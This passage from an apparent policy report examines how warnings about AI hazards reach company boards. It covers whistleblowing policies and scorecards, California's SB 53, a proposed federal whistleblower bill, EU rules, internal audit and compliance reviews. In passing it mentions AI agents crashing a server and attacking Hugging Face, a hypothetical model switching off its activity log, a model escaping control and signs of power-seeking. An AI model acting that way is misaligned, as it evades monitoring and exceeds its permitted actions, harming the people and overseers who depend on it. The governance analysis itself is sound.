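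Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy and to have the policy reviewed internally and externally. AIWI considers this the first such public commitment by a frontier AI company. Anthropic had earlier shared some information about the reporting channel's use with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, but AIWI wants the company to publish results regularly.

### What other companies have made public

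The Future of Life Institute looked for whistleblowing policies at eight companies in late 2025. Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, it found this:

| Company | What was public |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, which describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation |
| Meta | A code of conduct that mentions an unpublished whistleblower policy, and a hotline |
| xAI | A statement that employees may warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety |
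| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics that directs reports to a compliance officer |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No policy |

In January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. It had said the same of Mistral a month earlier. In its July report, the Future of Life Institute asks Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai to establish and publicise such policies.

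Google's transparency about whistleblowing is disputed. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, praised it in an interview with Fortune (2025). Google DeepMind told the institute that it had a public policy, but linked only to the code of conduct and said it also had several internal policies. It answered detailed questions about these, so it was more open than before, but employees and job applicants still could not read the full rules.

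Companies in other industries publish more. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, in which 54% published statistics about their whistleblowing cases. It also names ASML, Heineken and ABN Amro among the companies that publish their policies.

### How the scorecards rate channels

The Future of Life Institute rated the companies' whistleblowing policies in detail for the winter 2025 edition of its index. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, calls the participation of five leading companies in its survey a win for transparency. The Future of Life Institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on about 30 criteria, in five groups:

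| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels, access and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The three leading companies scored well on inviting reports but poorly on handling them. Every company received zero for a right of appeal, for checking on reporters for a year after an investigation, and for measuring the system's effectiveness. The policies do much more to encourage employees to speak up than to make sure anyone passes on their concerns.

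These numbers are less precise than they look because the institute combined public documents with companies' unverified answers. Google stated in the survey that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 days and reaches an outcome within 90, and that reporters may go to the board or regulators if it misses those deadlines. It still scored zero for acknowledging reports on time and only two for giving feedback within three months. The reviewers apparently gave little credit for promises they could not see in a policy. That is defensible, but it means a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a weak process. The scores also predate OpenAI's current policy and the publication of Anthropic's.

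The newest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Three of the four indicators in its governance category concern whistleblowing: the policy's transparency, its quality, and the company's reporting culture and record. Seven outside experts graded each category and chose their own weights for the indicators. Anthropic received a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four companies failed.

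A governance grade is weak evidence about safety climate because it also depends on a company's legal structure, and readers can't separate the two. OpenAI's grade also predates the attack on Hugging Face and the October dismissals. The institute's published reasons can be more informative than its letter grades. It describes Meta's policy as reasonable on paper but "undermined" by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and other efforts to suppress dissent.

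Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred a former employee from promoting her critical book about the company. She may be Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook. At a public event in London, she gestured to her fellow speaker to answer whenever the conversation approached the subject. Meta's current employees can draw conclusions from this about how the company treats critics, whatever its whistleblowing policy promises them.

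*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) looked only at safety frameworks, scoring 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes risk culture, audit and board oversight, was 20%.

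A company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 75% on risk governance, so most companies could improve a lot by copying commitments a competitor has already made. Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored written commitments, which may differ from practice, and that they focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was. A company that describes its hotline in a separate document might also get little credit for it in a score based on the framework.

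None of these ratings measures safety climate as industrial researchers do, which would involve asking employees whether managers delay launches and whether people who report problems suffer for it. A company could therefore raise its score by rewriting a document that its engineers have never read.

### Whether more reports mean fewer problems

The best evidence that internal reporting helps comes from ordinary listed companies. AIWI describes a 2020 study by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts involved were lower.

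This is evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a badly run company. Reports may let managers fix problems before a regulator or plaintiff finds them, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. The association alone can't show which explanation is right, but under either one, a board should not treat a low number of reports as good news. The result resembles Edmondson's finding that hospital units with better leadership recorded more errors.

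An EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies provides weaker support. A third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. EQS sells compliance software, so it has an interest in such results, and companies could report only the losses they knew about.

Fines and lawsuits are also imperfect proxies for the outcomes that worry an AI company's directors. They arise from wrongdoing that laws already define, and they are common enough to compare across a thousand companies. Nobody can yet make the same comparison among AI developers, because there are few of them, the worst harms have not happened, and no major developer publishes figures on its internal reports.

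### The case for keeping things confidential

AI companies want to limit what employees can disclose to outsiders. OpenAI argues that its technology has implications for US national security, and that raising a concern is different from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements therefore still prohibit employees from disclosing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. Transformer describes executives' fear that staff would release whatever they liked and call it whistleblowing. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets.

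There are good reasons to keep safety concerns confidential. A document that proves a model is dangerous may also explain how to build it, and a researcher who sends the document to a journalist can't control who reads it next. Keeping an investigation confidential also protects the person who raised the concern and anyone wrongly accused.

It's much harder to justify keeping the whistleblowing policy itself secret. The policy describes who receives reports, deadlines and rights, and AIWI argues that it contains no trade secrets. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Publishing outcome figures is more difficult because a small company may receive so few safety reports that colleagues could guess who sent them. Such a company could publish totals over several years and give its board the details.

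Secrecy also makes a trustworthy internal route more important, because employees who may not take evidence outside need someone inside who will examine it and has the authority to act. The independent body proposed in the Right to Warn letter could help with both problems, since its experts could examine confidential evidence under a duty not to disclose it. The outside firms that run hotlines don't fill this role, because they provide a way to send reports but don't judge whether a model is dangerous. AIWI's Third Opinion is a partial substitute that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

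### Why a good channel may go unused

Some people hope that a channel can make up for a poor safety climate by letting employees avoid a manager who does not want to hear bad news. To see how far this can work, suppose that management delivers 26% of warnings to the board, as in the earlier calculation, and that a channel offers a separate, independent route. With invented figures for the channel, the reporting rate would be:

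| Employees who use the channel | Reports that Compliance forwards | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.63 |

If few employees trust the channel, even a compliance team that forwards every report barely improves what the board hears. Increasing the channel's use from 10% to 50% has a much larger effect. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats the two routes as independent, when employees who fear their manager may well expect the same treatment from Compliance.

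Some insiders AIWI interviewed suspected that a formal report would achieve nothing or even be a trap. One former insider said managers automatically found out when someone took training on the whistleblowing process. If so, the company discouraged people from using the channel before they had learned how it worked. AIWI does not identify the company, and a single account can't show how common the practice is.

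The warnings at OpenAI are consistent with this problem, since neither the e-mails about monitoring nor Balesni's proposal is known to have gone through the Integrity Line. The employees may have distrusted it, or they may have been able to reach senior people without it. Successful anonymous reports are also unlikely to become public, so the known cases probably understate how often the line is used.

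A Transformer journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that almost all of them tried an official channel and failed before they went to the media. They could find the channel but had difficulty getting an answer. A company that gives each safety report a prompt, reasoned reply can gradually persuade employees that reporting is worthwhile, especially if they see a report delay a launch. A channel can therefore improve the safety climate, although whether employees submit the first reports depends on the existing climate.

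A channel can also discourage reporting. If an employee reports a hazard, hears nothing for two months and then gets a poor performance review, colleagues may conclude that using the channel is riskier than staying silent, even if the review had nothing to do with the report. Directors who hear from Compliance that it received no safety reports last year should therefore ask how many employees know about the channel and what happened to the last person who used it.

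## Whistleblower law and required reports to directors

Companies write the rules for their internal channels for raising concerns and can change them at any time. Legislators can set a minimum standard for all companies, mainly in two ways. They can protect employees from retaliation by letting them take legal action if their employer punishes them for raising a concern. They can also require companies to pass employees' warnings on to their boards.

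A warning reaches directors only if someone voices it and it is passed on, so the effects of whistleblower protection and required reports to directors multiply. If protection doubled the share of noticed hazards that employees report, and the requirement doubled the share of those reports that reach directors, directors would hear of four times as many hazards. United States law has relied mainly on protection, which has a large gap for AI employees.

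### Why legal dangers fall outside most US law

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railway and food industry employees, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI. States have also passed their own laws, and the most important for AI companies is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the state. The section prohibits retaliation against employees who report a suspected violation of any law, whether to a government agency or within the company. An employer who violates it may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages and penalties, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations.

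Section 1102.5 covers only reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that a model can, with a little effort, give very effective help to someone making biological weapons. If the company releases the model without breaking any law, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who tells the government. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that signers of the 2024 Right to Warn letter had the same complaint.

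Federal securities law has a different gap, which affects people who report only to their own board. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects whistleblowers who report violations of securities law, and entitles them to double back pay if their employer retaliates. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, said the company fired him after he told senior managers about suspected violations. He had not told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC.

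An employee who wants Dodd-Frank's protection therefore has to go to the regulator, even if a director could fix the problem faster. An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, protects internal reports at publicly traded companies, but only about fraud and related offences. Anthropic's employees have been able to rely on it since the company's shares began trading in November 2026. It could help someone who tells a manager that Anthropic has misled investors about a model's safety, but not someone who says only that the model is dangerous.

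Contracts and trade secret law add to the risk. A company can ask its staff to sign away their right to disclose information unless a whistleblower statute makes such agreements unenforceable. A court might later refuse to enforce the agreement, but few employees want to test that. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who gives the government confidential test results about a danger that breaks no law can't count on this immunity.

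### Who can report what under SB 53

California's SB 53 closes part of the gap. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both conditions. However, when Anthropic wrote to legislators in support of the bill, it had named itself among the developers the bill would govern.

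The new protection is for a "covered employee", whom the statute defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such employees may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. According to the definitions published by the legal reference site FindLaw, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and if the model does one of three things:

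- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but does not have to be right. They may report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. A developer may not use a contract to prevent such a report.

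SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, in addition to its rules on safety frameworks and false statements. Breaking any of these rules is illegal, so California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation.

| What the person reports | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
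| A violation of SB 53 or another law | Protected | Protected | Generally not protected |
| A lesser danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the definition might include everyone who works on information security, or only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The hypothetical researcher whose model switched off its activity log would probably qualify, because testing for such behaviour is her job. A product engineer who found the same behaviour in customers' logs might not. Employees who are unsure whether the law protects them have to decide whether to report before a court settles the question.

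The threshold also makes it harder for employees to decide whether to report. An employee may be convinced that a model is dangerous but unable to estimate whether an accident would injure 20 people or 200. LawAI notes that even a model that could kill hundreds might fall outside the definition if the deaths happened separately, and that a large cyberattack directed by a human would not count.

### The duty to inform directors

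SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. According to the text published by FindLaw, the company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

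This duty addresses a weakness of company policies by preventing a compliance team from deciding that the directors don't need to know. The directors see the response alongside the report, so they can judge whether management took the concern seriously. After receiving the report, they can hardly claim ignorance if stockholders later accuse them of failing in their duty of oversight.

Several features limit what directors will learn:

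- A quarter is a long time in AI development. If an employee had used the channel on 4 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server, the company could have met its quarterly deadline by telling directors at the end of September. The attack on Hugging Face happened about a week after the crash.
- The company runs the channel and prepares the quarterly reports. The statute requires it to share the disclosures themselves, but does not explicitly prohibit it from summarising them. A summary could soften a warning in the same way as a manager's report.
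- The exception applies only if an employee alleges wrongdoing. If a researcher writes that a risk assessment omitted a failed test but blames nobody, the executive who approved the assessment will receive her report.
- The duty covers the developer's own officers and directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board, and Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the statute does not clearly entitle either group to the reports.

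Sarbanes-Oxley requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. Directors are therefore responsible for the complaint channel, whereas under SB 53 the company runs it and informs directors later. An AI company's board could voluntarily combine the two by putting its safety committee in charge of the channel and asking to receive urgent reports within days.

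LawAI also found that employees may submit anonymous reports in good faith, but SB 53 protects them against retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who is sincere but mistaken could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them. The law doesn't explicitly prohibit companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

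OpenAI's written policy does not mention the quarterly reports, but directors at any large developer can easily check whether they get them. If they have received none since the law took effect, either nobody has used the channel or the company has not followed the law.

### What a whistleblower can win

Employees who sue under SB 53 have less to prove than plaintiffs in most civil cases. They must show that their protected report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A company that dismisses a safety researcher without recording why therefore takes a considerable risk.

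A court can also act before the trial, for example by ordering the company to suspend the retaliation. In deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, who may be less willing to speak up after seeing what happened to a colleague who did. Employees who win can also recover their legal fees.

The fine for retaliation is a much weaker deterrent. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Damages and an embarrassing trial are more likely to influence the company's behaviour, but only if employees believe they could win. Employees also have to find a lawyer and endure a lawsuit against a much richer opponent.

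### How the protection became narrower

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected more people. An expert panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties. In early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, legislators removed contractors and limited the new protection to covered employees. According to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), the amendments also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

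The loss of protection for contractors matters because AI companies often use them to attack models to find weaknesses and to evaluate safety. A contractor who finds a hazard may depend on one company for most of their income. The company can also decline to renew the contract, which is harder to recognise as retaliation than a dismissal.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, asked those involved why they had narrowed the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored it, said that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. He feared that if the protections covered too many people, more of them would use the law unfairly against the companies. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments. According to the San Francisco Public Press, his communications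 director said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

Employees may report a catastrophic risk before anything happens, and they may report violations that have harmed nobody, such as a false statement about safety tests. The San Francisco Public Press article therefore goes too far when it claims that, except in predicted catastrophes, employees have protection only after someone has suffered harm. The statute uses a list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, to define which employees are covered, but it doesn't limit their reports to those incidents. The critics' objections to the exclusion of contractors and the high threshold for reporting dangers that break no law are stronger.

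There is no official count yet of people who have used the law. The attorney general's first annual report on disclosures by covered employees is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will cover disclosures that the attorney general has reviewed, so it can't show how many reports stayed within companies or reached their directors. A low number could mean that internal channels work well, that employees don't know about the law, or that they are afraid to use it.

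The state has taken some steps to make external reports easier. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, covered employees can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, whose staff must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the attorney general's office also planned to hire an AI expert. Expertise matters because when a reported danger breaks no law, the office has no violation to prosecute, and LawAI finds no clear mandate for it to intervene then.

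### The proposed federal act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties, would protect many more people. It covers current and former employees and contractors, and it isn't limited to frontier developers. They could report two kinds of problem:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.
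- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and requires only that the employee reasonably believe the problem exists. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and to supervisors and others within the company who could deal with the problem. It would therefore protect employees who report only internally, as Somers did; Dodd-Frank did not protect him.

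The violation is defined as a failure to respond to a danger, and the first engineer to notice a hazard may report it before the company has had a chance to respond. An employer could argue that this engineer has not reported a violation. A court might reject this narrow reading, but Congress could avoid the dispute by protecting reports of the danger itself.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. Employers could not require staff to waive these rights or to take disputes to private arbitration. The bill protects employees better than SB 53 does, but it does not require a company to have an internal reporting channel or to tell its directors anything, so whether a warning reaches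 them would depend on company policy.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure is quick, but a single senator can block it. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill was probably one of them, and it was still pending on 5 November.

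The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They probably will, because it has Democratic co-sponsors, but new committee leaders may have other priorities.

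Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's SB 53, with federal rules. One of the bill's two authors is now revising it to override only less stringent state laws. If Congress replaced SB 53's reporting duties without adopting an equivalent, directors could lose their quarterly reports.

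### Known warnings under the two texts

The cases at OpenAI show how much these definitions matter. The table applies the wording of SB 53 and the federal bill to those cases, although one event predates SB 53 and no court has ruled on any of these questions.

| Warning | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's memo on weak security, 2023 | Doubtful, since the theft of a model is not itself a listed danger | Covered as a security vulnerability |
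| Objection to ChatGPT's erotic mode, 2026 | Not covered as a catastrophic risk | Uncertain |
| E-mails to executives about monitoring, 2026 | Covered if the authors had reason to fear a catastrophe or a violation of SB 53 | Probably covered |
| Researchers' contacts with METR and Redwood, 2026 | Not covered, since neither is a listed recipient | Not covered, for the same reason |

The monitoring e-mails are the most important example. The employees who wrote them may have been unable to show that an escaped agent could cause $1 billion in damage. But if OpenAI's framework promised monitoring that the company did not provide, they could have reported that as a violation instead. A company that makes its framework vaguer therefore reduces what its staff can safely report.

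Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill names directors as recipients of whistleblower reports. SB 53 refers to a person with authority over the employee, and the federal bill refers to supervisors and people working for the employer. A court would probably accept that a company's board has authority over its staff. It is less clear whether an employee who wrote to OpenAI's nonprofit committee or an Anthropic trustee would be protected. Legislators should name governance bodies in the law, because nearly all the warnings known to have reached directors came from insiders who approached them personally.

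### European rules

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group of people, including employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and board members, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. Since 2 August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they may go straight to a public authority. The directive also protects disclosure to the public in limited cases, such as when there is an imminent danger. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another justification.

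The directive, like California's general statute, covers breaches of law. But more dangers involve a breach under EU law, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An engineer who believes that a company has ignored a serious risk can often describe this as a breach, without having to predict how many people the risk could kill.

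The EU whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It does more than SB 53 to protect whistleblowers but less to ensure that boards learn of their reports, because companies don't have to pass the reports on to directors.

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. They can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Reports go to the AI Office, so a company's directors may learn of a hazard only when the office asks about it.

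These rules are of uncertain value to most frontier AI researchers. Many work outside the EU, in California or London, under contracts subject to other laws. An employee in San Francisco can send information to the AI Office, but may not be able to use European law against an American employer that retaliates.

### Which dangers should be covered

Business groups including CalChamber and TechNet argued against a special standard for AI. They wrote to legislators that whistleblower laws deliberately refer to illegal acts so that the standard is clear to everyone. They said that people in AI research may disagree significantly about what is risky, and that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" are subjective. They also claimed that existing law was enough, but they mistakenly cited Sarbanes-Oxley, which deals with fraud, as a law that protects reports of dangers to public safety.

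Some states already have a broader standard. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York has a similar standard and, unlike California, also protects contractors. New York will rely on this law to protect AI employees when its frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois and New York standards apply to employers in all industries, so legislators could examine claims in those states to find out how often people abuse the standards.

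Trade secrets are a serious concern. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could legally obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its employees. A public description of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it. Both risks depend on who receives the information, and a law can cover many dangers while protecting only reports to the company itself, a regulator or a lawyer. Internal reports don't reveal secrets to competitors, so trade secrets are a poor reason to exclude contractors or lesser dangers from the protection given to those reports.

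The risk of unfounded claims is a better argument for a narrow law. Safety researchers discuss dangers every day, so almost any who were dismissed could point to a warning they had given earlier. Under SB 53's rules on proof, the company might then have to defend an ordinary personnel decision with clear and convincing evidence. If managers became afraid to dismiss safety staff, they might hire fewer of them. A requirement of reasonable belief excludes some weak claims, but a company would still have to pay lawyers to show that a claim was weak.

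Employees have trouble proving retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues cite the vice president whom OpenAI dismissed in January, because the company gave an unrelated reason and outsiders can't tell whether it was the real one. Narrow definitions make proof harder, since the employee must first show that the law covered the report. Employees have good reason not to report a danger if they expect to spend a year arguing about whether it was catastrophic.

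The case for a "substantial danger" standard is therefore strongest for reports within the company and to regulators. A mistaken internal report usually takes up some of an expert's time, while a missed warning could lead to serious harm. Stricter conditions make more sense for public disclosures, which nobody can take back.

### Whether legal protection changes reporting

Legal protection can encourage employees to speak up only if it reduces the loss they expect from doing so. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection and found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that employees won only 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals. Some of these claims were probably weak, but the figures would not have reassured an employee who knew them. Even winning may not restore a career, as Lukasz Krupski's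 experience after Tesla shows.

Other research suggests that people speak up more when they have less to lose. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (2021), found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety when their states raised unemployment benefits. These benefits replace some of the income lost with a job, and workers don't have to sue to get them. They would mean little to a highly paid AI researcher, but by the same logic, a guarantee of vested equity might matter more than a right to sue.

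Rewards may have a stronger effect than protection. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied fraud at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, but only 14% in other industries. Health care fraud often involves government money, and the False Claims Act gives people who expose it a share of what the government recovers. *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), from Chuck Grassley's office, puts recoveries since Congress strengthened the act in 1986 at about $85 billion. That figure doesn't measure how many employees who knew of a fraud reported it.

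This evidence applies poorly to AI hazards. A fraud case can yield money for the government to pay a reward, but a warning that prevents an accident does not. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal act offers rewards. Most of the research also concerns reports to outside authorities, and higher rewards for those reports could lead employees to bypass a board that would have acted.

Protection from retaliation also does not address other reasons employees stay silent, such as the fear of being labeled negatively or the belief that a report will change nothing. A monthly update and a quarterly report to directors may weaken that belief, because employees can see that someone has to respond. Ganz and Koch cite research that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. If so, SB 53 could change what boards hear even if few employees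 sue. There is no evidence yet that it has done so at an AI company.

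## Audits, staff surveys and outside evaluators

Internal channels and whistleblower laws inform a board only when an employee comes forward. A board that doesn't want to wait can survey the staff, send auditors to read records, or let outside evaluators test the models and question the people who build them. These methods require less courage from any one employee, but they still depend on what people write down and how openly they answer questions.

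### Internal audit

In many large companies, product teams manage the risks they create, while specialists such as compliance and security staff support and challenge them. Internal audit, which is independent of management, checks both groups and usually reports to the board's audit committee, as Schuett explains. The head of internal audit tells directors how far they can trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks. For example, the risk officer might report that a model showed no dangerous capability, and the auditor might add that the team training the model had also chosen the tests.

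Schuett suggests that auditors at an AI company examine how it decides which capabilities to test for, and challenge potentially biased interpretations of the results. They could attend meetings, interview staff and review documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in practice. An engineer who answers an auditor's questions is also less conspicuous than one who files a report, because the auditor talks to everyone on the team.

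Auditors could estimate the reporting rate, which directors otherwise have to guess. They would draw a random sample of serious hazards from test logs, incident tickets and team messages, and check how many appear in the board's papers. If 9 out of 30 did, the estimate would be 30%, although with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. In the earlier example, releasing models unless warned became as good as delaying them all when the reporting rate reached 56%, which is above even the top of that range. The estimate would probably be too high, because it leaves out hazards that employees noticed but never wrote down, and there may be many of those in a poor climate.

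Schuett also proposes internal audit as a contact for whistleblowers, though this is not one of its typical roles. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor does not answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. The auditor also works for the company, so the engineer can share confidential details. However, the auditor may have to investigate the engineer's own team, and the questions could reveal who complained.

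Schuett acknowledges several limits of internal audit. Audits irritate people and may delay a release by weeks or months, although he thinks a delay could be in the company's interest. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Few people know both AI and auditing, so a company would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing. Studies from other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. In a 2024 version of his article, Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function.

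### Compliance reviews and guarded employees

Internal auditors are paid by the company they audit, which can limit their independence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues for having an outside firm check whether a developer follows its own framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

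The value of a review depends on what the reviewers are allowed to see. Organisation charts and board minutes are easy and safe to share, but they show reviewers nothing about the safety culture or the staff's experience. Process documents and approval e-mails can establish that a procedure exists. To learn whether people follow it, reviewers have to interview staff, attend meetings or trace a piece of work from start to finish. To check technical claims, they also need test results and system logs. The most minimal review that Homewood and colleagues describe uses only sources such as charts and minutes, so directors would be paying for a review of documents they have mostly seen already.

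Reviewers can turn a framework's commitments into a checklist. One of the paper's sample items is whether the company maintains a protocol for escalating incidents. A company could pass this item even if everyone is afraid to use the protocol. A compliance review can also miss dangers the framework doesn't cover.

Interviews could fill some of these gaps if employees spoke freely. According to research that Homewood and colleagues cite, employees may tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with upper management. But they may censor themselves because they fear retaliation or doubt that anything will change. Some worry that talking to an outsider breaches a confidentiality agreement. A record that the company knew of a possible harm and did not respond could also help prove negligence in court.

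Employees may also stay silent because they share in the rewards. The paper cites a study which found that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they all stand to gain, and suggests that a rise in an AI company's market value could have this effect. Anthropic's staff now have a public share price to consider. Reading employees' messages doesn't solve the problem, because employees who expect this may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

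The proposed remedies differ in how much they are likely to help:

- Management can explain exactly what confidentiality agreements cover and what staff should tell reviewers. This costs almost nothing, and it addresses the uncertainty that followed OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in a dispute over outside contacts.
- Reviewers can hold private interviews that are credibly anonymous. They would need to interview many people who have nothing to report, so that an invitation does not mark anyone as a critic.
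- Anonymous surveys and stronger whistleblower protection can reduce the fear of retaliation.
- Companies can pay bonuses for compliance and penalise noncompliance. This could backfire, since a team whose pay depends on passing has a reason to hide its failures, as factories with injury targets did.

Reviewers have an incentive to be lenient because they want to keep a large client, and the conflict of interest is worse if they also sell it other services. The board and management would generally both receive the detailed report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could get a similar one, and employees could get a lightly redacted version. Employees whom the reviewers had interviewed could then check whether the report matched what they had said.

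### Surveying the whole staff

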